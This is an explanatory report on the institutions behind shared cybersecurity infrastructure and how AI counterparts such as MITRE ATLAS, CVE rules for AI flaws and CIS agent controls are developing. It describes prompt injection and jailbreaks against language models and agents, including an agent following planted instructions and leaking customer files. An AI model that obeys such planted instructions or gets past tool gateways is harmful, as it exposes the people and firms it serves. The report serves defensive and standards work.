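# Shared institutions for AI security: who could do for AI what MITRE, CIS, the FAIR Institute, BitSight and Verizon do for cybersecurity

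## The five organisations and what they supply

Shared security infrastructure consists of the lists, standards, data and services that many organisations rely on but none could sensibly build alone. Five organisations supply much of it for ordinary cybersecurity. MITRE, an American non-profit, keeps the public list of known software flaws and a catalogue of attackers' methods. The Center for Internet Security (CIS) publishes lists of safeguards. The FAIR Institute promotes a way of expressing security risk in money, BitSight sells ratings of how secure a company looks from outside, and a research team at the telecoms company Verizon compiles yearly statistics on data breaches. These products only partly cover the flaws, attacks and losses that AI systems bring, and several bodies have started to build counterparts for AI.

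### One flaw, from first report to budget request

React is a free code library that developers use to build websites. On 29 November 2025 a researcher, Lachlan Davidson, reported a flaw in its server-side code through Meta's bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find flaws. An attacker could use the flaw to run any code on an unpatched server by sending one crafted web request, without a password. Meta's staff confirmed the flaw on 30 November, and according to React (2025), the fix and the public notice came out together on 3 December.

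Suppose a retailer runs its online shop on React, and its security team reads the notice on 4 December. The team first has to be sure that everyone is talking about the same flaw. The notice carried the identifier CVE-2025-55182, from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public list that gives each known software flaw one identifier. The team can search for that number in its scanner, its suppliers' bulletins and its own repair tickets. The search is reliable only if the flaw has a single number, and that week this one had two. The second, CVE-2025-66478, had been issued for the same flaw as it appears in Next.js, a popular framework built on React. The security company Rapid7 explained in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) that the second number was dropped because the root cause was the same. Tenable, which makes scanning software, had tied its Next.js check to the second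 number and had to move it to the first. In the meantime, a customer who searched under one number could easily have missed advice filed under the other.

The team next wants to know how attackers will use the flaw, and how to slow them down if patching takes a day or two. ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods, gives each one a number. The Center for Internet Security's advisory of 5 December, *A Vulnerability in React Server Component (RSC)* (2025), lists the flaw under T1190, "Exploit Public-Facing Application". A team that has dealt with T1190 before may already have alarms and defences for it. The advisory also lists ATT&CK's countermeasures, such as separating the exposed server from the rest of the network.

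The same advisory cites fourteen safeguards from the CIS Controls. A control is a stated safeguard that an organisation can put in place and an assessor can check. Under Safeguard 7.4, for instance, an organisation updates its applications automatically at least once a month. Monthly updates would have been far too slow for this flaw. Rapid7 confirmed on 4 December that working attack code was public, and a day later the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its list of those that attackers are known to exploit. The control gives the team a patching process that already works when an emergency comes. The deadline has to come from elsewhere, and in this case the Center advised updating immediately after testing.

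Updating means closing the shop for an evening in December, and the sales director objects. Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a model for settling such disputes in what the FAIR Institute, in *Partners*, calls the language of business, "dollars and cents". If the team puts the chance of a break-in over the weekend at 10% and the loss from one at $3 million, waiting carries an expected loss of $300,000, against perhaps $80,000 in missed sales. (The numbers are invented, and a proper FAIR estimate works with ranges.)

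The retailer also depends on suppliers whose servers it cannot inspect. It can check their security ratings, which are scores that a rater computes from outside an organisation, usually without its cooperation. In 2021 Moody's, the credit-rating company, described BitSight's ratings as daily scores between 250 and 900. A good score does not show that a supplier has fixed this particular flaw, but BitSight also has scan data for that purpose. Its *CVE-2025-55182 Details* reports 4,753 sightings in the United States, about half of those it lists by country. By industry, 96% of the sightings are listed under technology companies. BitSight attributes this to hosting firms, which own the machines their customers use, so a retailer's exposed server may well be listed under another company's name.

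Months later the team asks for more staff to handle patching, and wants to show that the December scramble was not a one-off. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports that attackers got in through an exploited flaw in 31% of breaches and through stolen or abused credentials in 13%. These percentages are based on 19,905 breaches, excluding employees' errors and misuse. The median time to fix a flaw completely rose from 32 days to 43. Organisations fully fixed 26% of the flaws on CISA's list, down from 38% the year before. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) states that the data end on 31 October 2025, so these figures do not cover the React flaw.

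### Five suppliers, five arrangements

The basic facts about four of the organisations come from their own accounts: MITRE's *Our Story*, Center for Internet Security's *About us*, FAIR Institute's *About* and BitSight's *Intelligence that outsmarts cyber risk*. Verizon is a large company whose main business is different, so the relevant date is the year of its first breach report, which Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch* (2026) gives as 2008. MITRE runs federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which are US research bodies that an outside organisation runs under government sponsorship.

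| Organisation | Founded | Legal form | Main shared product | Main type of payer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE | 1958 | Private non-profit company; runs six of the 42 FFRDCs | CVE (1999) and ATT&CK (2013) | US federal agencies |
| Center for Internet Security | 2000 | Non-profit | CIS Controls; CIS Benchmarks (guides to the secure settings of single products) | Members and buyers of its tools and services |
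| FAIR Institute | 2016 | Non-profit professional association | Standards and training for the FAIR model | Sponsoring vendors, above all Safe Security |
| BitSight | 2011 | Private company with outside investors | Security ratings | Subscribers |
| Verizon | 2008 (first report) | Research team inside a telecoms company | Yearly *Data Breach Investigations Report* | Verizon itself; contributors supply data |

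Nobody planned these five organisations as a set. The US Air Force sponsored MITRE's creation to help design an air-defence system, four decades before CVE. MITRE now runs the CVE list on behalf of CISA (MITRE, 2024). CIS began with its Benchmarks. It gained the Controls, for which many people now know it, only in 2015, when another non-profit, the Council on CyberSecurity, joined it. Tony Sager, who tells this history in Center for Internet Security's *20 Years of Creating Confidence in the Connected World*, recalls that the founders wanted to create value by sharing rather than by protecting intellectual property. CIS funds itself by selling memberships, ready-secured system images and security services.

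Three of the five are non-profits, but their funding differs. Federal sponsors pay for MITRE's CVE programme, while CIS relies largely on income from customers. The FAIR Institute depends partly on Safe Security, which sells software for pricing cyber risk. According to the Institute's own *Founder & Advisor*, Safe Security pays a large portion of the costs of workgroups and events and in return is the exclusive technology adviser. Under the rules on the Institute's *General Member Form*, staff of vendors that do not sponsor the Institute cannot become members. These arrangements make it harder to call the Institute neutral, meaning that its decisions are not controlled by a party that gains or loses from them.

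The two companies differ just as much from each other. BitSight is funded by subscriptions and investors, including $250 million from Moody's in 2021, according to its own timeline. Verizon gives its report away and depends for its data on almost a hundred outside contributors, including police forces, forensic firms and insurers. No single institutional form produced all five products, so proposing "a non-profit" or "a government centre" for AI security leaves largely open who will pay and who will decide.

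### Why such products are scarce, and why users gather round one

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else and the supplier cannot easily keep out people who do not pay. The CVE list fully has the first property, because the retailer's search takes nothing from anyone. It has the second only partly, because MITRE could put the list behind a paywall. But that would destroy much of the list's value, since software makers would be publishing warnings under numbers that many of their customers could not look up, and researchers without access would make up their own names.

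This leads to too little supply. If a list costs $10 million a year to run and saves each of 10,000 companies $5,000, its total benefit is $50 million, five times its cost. Yet no company would pay more than $5,000 for it, and each does best if it reads the list for free while the others pay. The list may never appear unless a government, a sponsor or sales of a related product fund it.

BitSight can run an ordinary business by restricting its ratings to paying customers, because an insurer that buys a rating of one company gets most of the benefit even if nobody else sees the score. CIS is a mixed case, with guidance that is more valuable when widely circulated and tools that it can sell. A product's funding probably depends more on how much of its value remains when access is restricted than on its founders' ideals.

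Concentration has a separate cause, which economists call a network effect. A product becomes more valuable to each user as others adopt it. Twenty security tools that each name flaws in their own way need 190 translation tables, one for every pair. With a common list, they need only twenty, one per tool. Even a better-written rival list would be worth less to a newcomer, because the newcomer's suppliers do not use it. When federal funding for CVE nearly lapsed in April 2025, Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, compared CVE to the Dewey Decimal System used in libraries. She wrote in a post that without it, "everyone is using a different catalog or no catalog at all" (quoted in KrebsOnSecurity, 2025).

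The products are also linked, so a challenger to any one of them would have to rebuild its connections to the others. Verizon's team records breaches in a vocabulary that it has mapped to both the CIS Controls and ATT&CK, and CIS notes in *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) that it has supplied data to Verizon's report for 13 years. The tendency towards a single supplier is strongest for identifiers, though. Several raters can work side by side, and a big one has an advantage mainly because scanning the whole internet costs about the same for a hundred customers as for BitSight's 3,500. Even with a single list of identifiers, the work can be shared, as hundreds of organisations already assign CVE identifiers under common rules.

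### What is different about AI systems

Much of any AI system is ordinary software. If the web server in front of a model has a flaw, the CVE programme can assign it an identifier and the retailer's team can patch it, as it patched React. The model itself is harder to deal with. Of the ways it differs from ordinary software, three matter most for shared products.

The same input can make a language model refuse on one run and comply on the next, because models usually pick each next word partly at random. This matters for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system reads so that the system follows them. If such an attack works 2% of the time and the tries are independent, an attacker who makes 100 of them has a chance of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, of succeeding at least once. Retraining that cuts the rate tenfold still leaves a chance of about 18%, so it is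 unclear whether the flaw counts as fixed. The React flaw, by contrast, was present in version 19.2.0 and gone in 19.2.1. An entry for an AI flaw therefore needs a success rate and the method used to measure it, and two careful testers may report different rates.

Many companies also use models that run on the provider's computers. The provider can change such a model, or the filters and standing instructions around it, without notice and under the same product name. A change may fix a weakness or introduce a new one, so last month's test result, or a rating based on it, may no longer apply. Some providers offer dated versions that they promise to keep stable for a time, but this does less to prevent changes to the filters and instructions than to the model itself.

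A great many products also depend on models from a handful of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Widespread dependence on one piece of code is not new, as React shows, but every React user could install the fix on its own servers. Only the provider can repair a hosted model, and the provider also holds most of the evidence about what went wrong. Many companies can suffer losses on the same day, which matters a great deal to anyone who prices risk by assuming that clients' losses are unrelated.

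These differences are the case for AI-native products, which are built for the flaws, attacks and losses peculiar to AI systems rather than merely extended to mention AI. Not every existing product necessarily needs an AI version. For example, controls on who may log in to a server apply equally well when the server runs a model.

### Securing AI, and using AI for security

People use "AI security" for two kinds of work that make quite different demands on shared infrastructure. One is protecting AI systems themselves. In 2024 a privately funded centre at MITRE worked with more than 15 companies, including Verizon's business arm, to extend ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, which is modelled on ATT&CK. The centre also opened a channel for anonymised reports of AI incidents. More organisations publish guidance on safeguards, and CIS has joined the US standards institute NIST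 and six other bodies and projects in a coalition to align their advice. *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation*, the coalition's launch announcement from CIS, describes a confusing mix of frameworks that often conflict, which is roughly what one would expect before users have settled on a common reference.

The other kind of work uses AI to find or fix flaws in ordinary software. Project Glasswing, run by the AI company Anthropic, uses advanced models to identify large numbers of vulnerabilities, according to CX Today's *AI Cybersecurity Needs Collective Defense, But Multiplying Alliances Risk Confusing Enterprise Buyers*. Such flaws fit the existing lists, but their number is a problem. CIS argues in *Security Stagflation* that the human capacity to check reports cannot grow with the supply of AI-generated ones, and it blames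 the resulting backlog for the closure of some programmes that took reports from outsiders.

Attackers also use AI against ordinary software, so far mostly for familiar techniques. Verizon found that the median attacker in its data sought AI help with 15 documented techniques, and that less than 2.5% of its observations of AI-assisted malware involved techniques with at most one known malware example. ATT&CK already covers most of this activity. The finding may become outdated, since the main dataset ends in autumn 2025 and Verizon flagged the growing capability of AI-assisted vulnerability research in 2026.

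Some tools fall under both headings. An AI agent that searches a company's code for flaws produces findings for CVE. If an attacker plants an instruction in that code and the agent follows it, the attack belongs in ATLAS.

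## Naming flaws and attack methods: from CVE and ATT&CK to AI catalogues

A CVE identifier names one flaw, such as the one in React, and matters less as people install the fix. An ATT&CK number names an attack method that works against thousands of products and may stay in use for decades. AI security needs both kinds of name, but so far it has a working catalogue of attack methods, ATLAS, and no settled way of numbering flaws in the models themselves.

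### From a finder's report to a scanner's alarm

Suppose a researcher finds a memory bug in an open-source library that companies use to run language models on their own servers. When the library loads a specially made model file, it writes past the end of the memory it has reserved, which an attacker can exploit to run code on the server. Before the bug becomes public, the researcher privately sends the maintainers a description of it and a file that triggers it, so that they can fix it. Security people call this coordinated disclosure.

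The flaw now needs a CVE identifier, which only a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) can assign. A CNA is an organisation authorised to assign identifiers within a stated scope, such as its own products. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the CNA whose scope fits best gets the first opportunity to assign the identifier, and this is often the product's maker. A small open-source project may well not be a CNA, but its maintainers can ask one that covers such projects, such as GitHub, which hosts much open-source code. Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* (2026) reports that there are more than 530 CNAs and that GitHub alone had published over 7,000 identifiers in 2026 by August.

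Some maintainers refuse to request a CVE number or never answer the researcher. The researcher can then go to MITRE, the CNA of last resort, which accepts requests from finders if it judges the claim unique and valid. If the flaw is already public and the best-placed CNA does not respond within 72 hours, that CNA loses the right to assign the number first. A Root, an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs, must then decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it is, the Root must have another CNA assign a number within 72 hours of learning that the first CNA did not.

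If all goes smoothly, GitHub reserves a number, the maintainers release version 2.4 with the fix and a public notice, and GitHub publishes the CVE record, ideally within 24 hours and within 72 at most. The record must name at least one product that is or may be affected, give the type or cause of the flaw, describe it in English and link to a public source other than the record itself. It should also identify the fixed versions. Here, the bug affects versions 2.0 to 2.3, and version 2.4 fixes it.

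NIST copies the record into its National Vulnerability Database, usually within about an hour (Edwards, 2026, *NIST Seeks Input on National Vulnerability Database Modernization*). NIST's analysts may then enrich the record by adding details such as a severity score and a machine-readable list of affected products. A company's scanner compares that list with the software on the company's servers and raises an alarm where it finds version 2.3.

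This last step can go wrong in many ways, partly because the library may sit inside a dozen commercial products under slightly different names. At a forum the CVE Program held in July, Aubrey Olandt of the software company Red Hat said that inconsistent naming and incomplete identifiers make it hard to connect a flaw in a component to the products that contain it, so people have to sort out false alarms by hand (CVE Program, 2026). To help with this, the CVE Board, which approves the programme's rules, has planned a pilot that would let suppliers add their own status information to the existing record of a component they use.

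### When two flaws get two numbers

The CVE rules define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit in a way that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers conditions or behaviour that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit security policy. Where there may be more than one vulnerability, the main test for counting them separately is whether each can be fixed independently.

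If the library writes too far only because it first miscalculated the size of the file, the two mistakes count as one vulnerability and get one number. If the researcher also finds that the library's web interface skips a password check, that flaw gets its own number, because fixing the memory bug would not fix it. A CNA that cannot tell whether two flaws can be fixed independently should assign a single number.

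Different rules apply when the same mistake appears in several products. Products that share the vulnerable code share a number, which is why the second identifier for the React flaw had to be withdrawn. If two libraries contain the same mistake in separately written code, each should get its own number. The default in case of doubt is also reversed, so a CNA that does not know whether the products share code should assign different numbers.

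CNAs still have plenty of room for judgement. If version 2.4 fixes only part of the flaw, for instance, the CNA may treat what remains as a new vulnerability or keep the old number. If a CNA has made a reasonable effort and still cannot decide, it should lean towards assigning an identifier so that people can discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue under one name, a rule that could matter a good deal for AI.

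### How ATT&CK describes an attack, and what ATLAS changes

An ATT&CK entry starts from a tactic, the attacker's goal at that point, and the technique is the method of achieving it. T1190, the technique that fits the React flaw, belongs to the tactic "Initial Access". Some techniques have narrower sub-techniques. Phishing, for example, includes malicious attachments and malicious links. After the description, the entry lists documented cases, with references, in which a named hacking group or piece of malware used the method, and then the mitigations that make it harder.

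ATLAS keeps this arrangement and adds tactics for stages that ordinary break-ins lack, such as getting access to a model and preparing an attack on it. It has techniques for prompt injection and for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its provider has trained or instructed it to refuse. Its case studies include demonstrations by researchers as well as real attacks. This was probably unavoidable, as few victims have published accounts of attacks on their AI systems, but it makes an ATLAS entry weaker evidence of actual use than an ATT&CK entry. A new filter lets users separate emerging threats from mature ones.

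The filter came out of Secure AI, the project through which MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense and its member companies extend ATLAS. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report what the project had added to ATLAS by April 2026:

- more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, many of them about language models and AI agents
- more than 10 mitigations
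- more than 20 case studies

ATLAS also moved to monthly releases, and the team published its first rapid report on an emerging AI security incident.

Cunningham and Dotter thank sixteen organisations. Five are banks: Citigroup, JPMorganChase, Lloyds Banking Group, National Australia Bank and Standard Chartered. Four are security firms: AttackIQ, CrowdStrike, Ensign InfoSecurity and Fortinet. The others are Booz Allen Hamilton, Fujitsu, HCA Healthcare, Microsoft, Siemens, Sopra Steria and Verizon Business. The contributors are mostly companies that use AI or defend those who do. The developers that hold the best records of attacks on their own models are largely missing, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. As a result, ATLAS may well learn about some attacks late, or only from outside researchers.

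MITRE plans to build an AI agent that draws on a searchable map of the ATLAS entries. The team has also written code that lets a company rehearse attacks on its own systems, beginning with prompt injection against an internal chatbot. It plans to publish the code and connect it to Caldera, MITRE's tool for simulating attackers. This work continues in the 2026 phase of the project.

Sundar (2025), in *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense*, announced a common platform for verifiable, reproducible reports of AI vulnerabilities, in collaboration with the CVE programme's AI group. The platform would have come closest to numbering individual AI flaws, but Cunningham and Dotter's list of results a year later does not include it.

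### A memory bug and a jailbreak

Now suppose a second researcher finds a jailbreak that works on three companies' hosted models. The table compares the jailbreak with the memory bug.

| Question | Memory bug in a library | Jailbreak on three hosted models |
|---|---|---|
| Who assigns the number? | A CNA that covers the library, or MITRE as a last resort | Each company has first refusal if it is a CNA for its own model; nobody numbers the jailbreak as a whole |
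| Which version is affected? | 2.0 to 2.3 | Whatever each company was running on the day of the test |
| What counts as fixed? | Version 2.4, which stays within its memory | No agreed success rate below which the flaw is closed |
| Which attack method is it? | T1190 in ATT&CK, if the server accepts files from the internet | The jailbreak technique in ATLAS |

The jailbreak may not get a CVE number at all. Under the rules, CNAs should not count behaviour without a security impact as a vulnerability. A model that gives a forbidden answer has broken its provider's usage policy, but the attacker has not gained access to anyone's system or data. CNAs also should not count the bypassing of "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation techniques, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. A model's trained refusals are arguably inherently imperfect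 in this sense, since they are known to fail sometimes. The CVE Board clarified this rule in August 2026, but a CNA would still have to decide whether it applies to language models.

There are also arguments for assigning a CVE number. CNAs must not base a decision solely on the type of technology, and the rules explicitly include artificial intelligence in this. Doubtful cases should get an identifier, and if consensus develops around a new kind of issue, the programme must consider changing its rules. The security impact also depends on what the model is connected to. If the same jailbreak makes an AI agent hand over a customer's files, confidentiality has clearly suffered, and it would be hard to argue that there is no vulnerability.

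If all three companies accepted the flaw, it would probably get three numbers, because they do not share code and retraining one company's model leaves the other two exposed. A customer of all three would then have to look up three records for what the researcher regards as one discovery, which is almost the reverse of the React case.

For applications built on a model, the number of CVE records depends on whether developers have a secure way to use the model, say by keeping it away from private files. If they do, each application that does not use it securely must get its own number. If no secure way exists, one number must cover them all. If the CNA is unsure, it should assign separate numbers. Experts disagree on whether a secure way exists for jailbreaks and prompt injection, so a strict reading of the rules could produce either one record or thousands.

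The CVE record format can accommodate hosted models. CNAs can identify a product by date as well as by version, and they must tag records that cover only hosted services. But a date helps a customer only if the provider discloses when it changed the model. The rules also don't require a record to state how often an attack succeeds.

The jailbreak is easy to catalogue in ATLAS, because an entry for a technique doesn't have to list an affected version or a fix. For the same reason, a bank cannot use ATLAS to find out whether the model behind its chatbot is currently vulnerable to this jailbreak.

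### Who else could number AI flaws

The CVE programme has been working on the question for two years. The security company Zafran dates the programme's AI Working Group to August 2024. In January 2025 the CVE Program (2025) noted "surprisingly mixed results" from a survey that asked the group's members which AI cases should get an identifier. By October the group had drafted a playbook for companies that release AI products, according to the minutes of a CVE Board meeting (2025). The playbook covered prompt injection and flaws in how software unpacks saved models. The group stressed that the software built around a model causes more of the problems than the model does. At the meeting, the Board was still discussing whether to publish the guidance as a white paper or a blog post.

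NVIDIA, which sells AI chips and software, argues more firmly that CVE identifiers should generally go to applications and frameworks, not models. It sorts most proposed model CVEs into three groups. Some are actually flaws in the software around the model. Others are supply-chain problems, such as tampered weights, which NVIDIA thinks should be tracked in other ways. The rest are statistical properties of models, such as memorising training data, which application designers have to work around.

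NVIDIA is a supplier and would prefer that not every model weakness be given a number. But it has a good practical argument, which is that a CVE number is most useful when the reader can do something about the flaw, and an application's developer can usually ship a fix. However, the jailbreak on three hosted models would then have no number, and customers can do least about that kind of flaw.

A jailbreak also has no settled classification. CVE records usually classify a flaw with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of the kinds of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities. CWE has an entry for prompt injection, but its guidance, in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, warns that jailbreaking may have a different root cause and need a different entry. Counting the AI flaws already on the CVE list also takes some work. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, built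 a system of AI agents to sort the records of 2021 to 2025 into three classes: unrelated to AI, AI supply chain, and adversarial attacks on AI. The invented library would presumably fall into the supply chain class.

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is an open catalogue with a wider scope than CVE, covering failures of fairness and performance as well as security. Zafran describes it as a taxonomy of AI failures at different stages of development. In AVID, a vulnerability is a general way in which AI systems fail, and each report documents one example. This structure suits the jailbreak well, because one vulnerability could carry three reports, one for each company's model. However, AVID's numbers will not help a security team much until suppliers and scanners use them too.

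OWASP, a non-profit best known for its list of the main security risks in web applications, has a similar top ten for applications that use language models. Prompt injection comes first in the 2025 edition. In December 2025, OWASP added a separate top ten for AI agents. Each entry is a broad category, so the lists do not compete with CVE, which numbers individual flaws. Developers use them to check that they have not forgotten a whole class of problem.

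*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2025), proposes a form for reporting AI flaws and practices to go with it, but does not catalogue the flaws themselves. Longpre and colleagues want researchers to file standardised reports that others can reproduce and sort quickly. They want providers to accept reports on a broad range of flaws and protect good-faith researchers from legal action. They also call for shared infrastructure to pass each report to everyone it may concern, and cite jailbreaks that transfer between providers' models as a reason for urgency.

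This proposal comes closest to handling the three-company jailbreak, because the report goes to all the companies at once, whether or not any of them agrees that a vulnerability exists. But someone has to receive the reports, check them and decide which ones describe the same flaw. The CVE programme does this for ordinary software and is already struggling with the volume.

### A list that is outgrowing its keepers

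Submissions of new CVE records rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026). Successive forecasts for 2026 have been higher. In February FIRST, an association of security response teams, predicted 50,000 new records for the year. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports that in April Jerry Gamblin, then at Cisco, expected 70,135, compared with 48,171 in 2025. By 18 September the total had passed 67,000, and SC Media (2026) gives a forecast of about 96,000 by the end of the year. The average was 132 records a day in 2025 and 174 in early 2026, and it must have been above 300 from mid-April to mid-September.

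NIST could not keep pace even before this year's jump. In 2025 it enriched nearly 42,000 records, 45% more than in any earlier year but about 6,000 fewer than were added that year. On 15 April 2026 it stopped trying to enrich every record. AlgeriaTech's *What NIST actually changed* lists the three groups that now take priority: flaws that attackers are known to exploit, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in "critical software" as a 2021 executive order defines it. NIST still lists the rest as "Lowest Priority", and users can email to ask for a particular record to be enriched. It has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score where the CNA has supplied one, and has moved backlogged records from before March 2026 to "Not Scheduled".

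The memory bug could easily fall outside all three groups. A young AI library may be popular with start-ups but have no federal users, and nobody may have exploited the bug yet. The quality of the bug's record would then depend on the CNA, and a company that relies on NIST's product lists might not be alerted.

People in the field disagree on how alarming the growth is. At the July forum Gamblin, by then at Empirical Security, argued that CVE exists to solve a naming problem. He said that more records mean more organisations are finding and documenting flaws, and that only a small share of the flaws ever needs urgent action. Panellists who handle the reports were more worried. Stig Palmquist, who works with open-source maintainers, described duplicates, false positives and AI-written submissions so long that the real findings are hard to assess. Both accounts can be true, because assigning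 a number takes little effort, but somebody still has to read each report and work out whether the flaw is real, new and worth fixing.

Much of the extra volume comes from using AI to find flaws in ordinary software, and much more may be coming. Partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. That is nearly twice the number of CVE records published by mid-September. The figure is hard to check because it comes from Anthropic's survey of some of its partners, and Anthropic itself thinks it is far too low. Many of these flaws will never need a CVE number, since CNAs should not assign one to a flaw in software that was never publicly available. Others may be waiting for a fix.

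The CVE Program's response includes the *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, a six-month trial in which frontier AI companies can assign CVE numbers to flaws they find in other people's products. The companies must supply reproducible evidence, have humans validate each finding and, where feasible, propose a fix. They may not assign a number if the product's supplier is itself a CNA. Otherwise, they can assign one after 72 hours if no other CNA has. These conditions shift checking work back towards the companies whose models create it, which seems fair, but 72 hours is a short time for a busy volunteer maintainer.

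CISA, which sponsors the CVE programme, published a plan on 23 September 2026 for moving it from a "Growth Era" to a "Quality Era". SC Media lists the proposed measures for the plan's four areas. Governance measures include how quickly the programme makes decisions and how many conflicts of interest it resolves. Participation measures include the number and variety of active CNAs, and data infrastructure measures include uptime and error rates. For the records themselves, the main measure is the share that meets defined quality criteria.

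Critics mostly like the plan's aims but doubt the plan itself. In IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026), Cian Heasley of the security firm Acumen Cyber said it sets no deadlines and no benchmarks for CISA's progress. In Starks's *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (2026), Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, called it the basis for a future framework rather than a full one. She added that CISA could measure many of the proposed indicators today but does not share the results. Without a published starting point, nobody outside CISA could confirm an improvement it reported in a few years.

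Tom Alrich, who leads an OWASP group on software identifiers, made the most specific complaint. He told Starks that he supports everything in the paper, along with "the flag, motherhood and apple pie", but in his view none of it addresses CVE's most important problem, which is that a large and growing share of new records has no machine-readable identifier for the affected software. His objection also weakens Gamblin's reassurance, because if CVE exists to solve a naming problem, a record that names the flaw but doesn't let scanners reliably identify the product solves only half of it. CISA's measure of record quality could cover this if the criteria end up requiring such an identifier.

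## Agreeing on safeguards: from CIS Controls to AI control lists

A security team that knows a flaw's number and how attackers exploit the flaw still has to decide which defences to set up first. Many teams use the CIS Controls to make this choice for ordinary computer systems. The current version, 8.1, came out in June 2024 and has 18 Controls, divided into 153 Safeguards. Several bodies are now writing similar lists for AI. They can borrow much of CIS's method, but it relies on an assessor being able to look at a system and see whether a safeguard is there, and a model's behaviour often cannot be checked this way.

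### How CIS gets experts to agree

An international group of companies, government agencies and individual experts drew up the first version of the Controls in 2008. Volunteers still do much of the work, in what CIS calls an "informal community process". People who defend networks, sell security tools or study attacks pool what they have seen and agree on the defences that would stop those attacks. CIS acknowledges that there is "no magic to the number 18" and that no analysis of attack data can yet prove that these 18 Controls are the best trade-off between protection and cost.

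So the list rests on the judgement of experienced people. For ordinary IT, that judgement draws on decades of break-ins, and Verizon's breach data provide a partial outside check. People who write AI control lists have far fewer real attacks to learn from, so their agreement is weaker evidence, even if they follow the same procedure.

Anyone may propose a change or object to one. Before version 7, for example, CIS (2018) published a draft and took public comments for two weeks, and its team then reviewed them. A volunteer panel of security experts maintains the list, and in practice CIS and the panel decide which changes to make.

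A company with two IT staff cannot work through 153 Safeguards, so CIS sorts them into three implementation groups according to an organisation's risks and resources. Everyone starts with the first group, 56 Safeguards that CIS calls "essential cyber hygiene". The second group adds 74, and the third adds the last 23, for organisations that typically employ security specialists and hold sensitive or regulated data. The groups rank the Safeguards, so a small company knows which 97 can wait.

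This grouping may suit AI less well. A ten-person business can rent the same AI agent as a bank and connect it to its payment system, so the harm an agent can do depends more on its connections than on the size of the business using it. In the ordinary Controls, the Safeguard that allows only authorised software to run starts at the second group, according to CIS. If the same grouping applied to agents, a small business could leave its agent's tools unrestricted and still meet all of the first group's requirements.

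### From a product setting to an automatic check

Under the Controls, an organisation should configure its servers securely. A CIS Benchmark explains what that means for one product, setting by setting. More than 100 Benchmarks cover over 25 product families. Each recommendation describes the setting, the reason for it, possible side effects and how to audit it. The recommendations come in levels. Dark Reading's *Security Via Consensus* explains that Level 1 settings should not affect performance much, while Level 2 settings may, and are meant for places where security matters most.

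The procedure for Benchmarks is more clearly defined than the one for the Controls. Experts on the product set the scope, then write and test a draft. CIS invites anyone to join the product's online community, where members propose changes by ticket and debate them in discussion threads. The product's maker may take part too. The CIS lead for that community reviews the feedback with the experts and revises the draft. A final review follows, lasting two weeks on average, and CIS publishes the Benchmark once the community has reached consensus. CIS's outline of the process does not define consensus or mention any appeal, so the CIS lead probably has considerable influence over when a debate ends.

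The result is precise enough for software to check. If a Benchmark requires screens to lock after at most 15 idle minutes, a program can read the setting on each machine and report a pass or a fail. CIS's own program, CIS-CAT Pro, does this, and CIS (2026) announced automatic checks for its Microsoft 365 Benchmark in April. The Controls are harder to automate because they are more general. In 2020, CIS published a specification of what to measure for each Safeguard, so that different tools assess a company the same way.

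### One rule for an AI agent, from principle to verdict

Suppose the retailer from the React example sets up an AI agent, a model that can act through software tools, to handle late orders. The agent needs three tools: one looks up an order, one tracks a parcel and one issues refunds of up to $50. The package it came in has twelve more, including tools that change prices and export the customer list.

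The principle that an AI agent may use only the tools its task needs is hard to assess, because people will disagree about what a task needs. A control makes it checkable by requiring a named manager to approve a written list of tools for each agent and the system to block all others. CIS's *Securing Agents and Autonomous Behavior* requires this kind of "strict tool allowlisting". It also requires limits on what each agent can do, access checks for every tool call, human approval of high-impact actions and a full record of what the agent did.

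The retailer then has to turn the control into a setting. It routes every tool call through a gateway, a program between the model and the company's systems. The gateway's configuration file lists the three approved tools, caps refunds at $50 and blocks everything else by default.

As evidence, the assessor collects four things:

- the approved list, with the manager's name and the date
- the gateway's configuration file
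- the log of tool calls for the past 30 days
- the gateway's response to a test request for the price-changing tool

The retailer passes if the file matches the list, the gateway blocks the test request, and the log shows no completed calls to unapproved tools. It fails if, for example, an engineer added the export tool for a one-off job and forgot to remove it.

Two assessors should reach the same verdict here, and a program could repeat most of the check every night. Whether the agent needs the refund tool is still a matter of judgement, but a named person has approved the answer.

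The check works because the gateway makes the decision, not the model. An attacker may well get the model to request the customer list, but the gateway will block the request. *Securing LLMs, AI Agents, and MCP* (Sander, 2026) states the general rule that a model's output should never count as permission to act. Jonathan Sander works for Astrix Security, which helped write CIS's AI guides.

### What 300 clean tests can show

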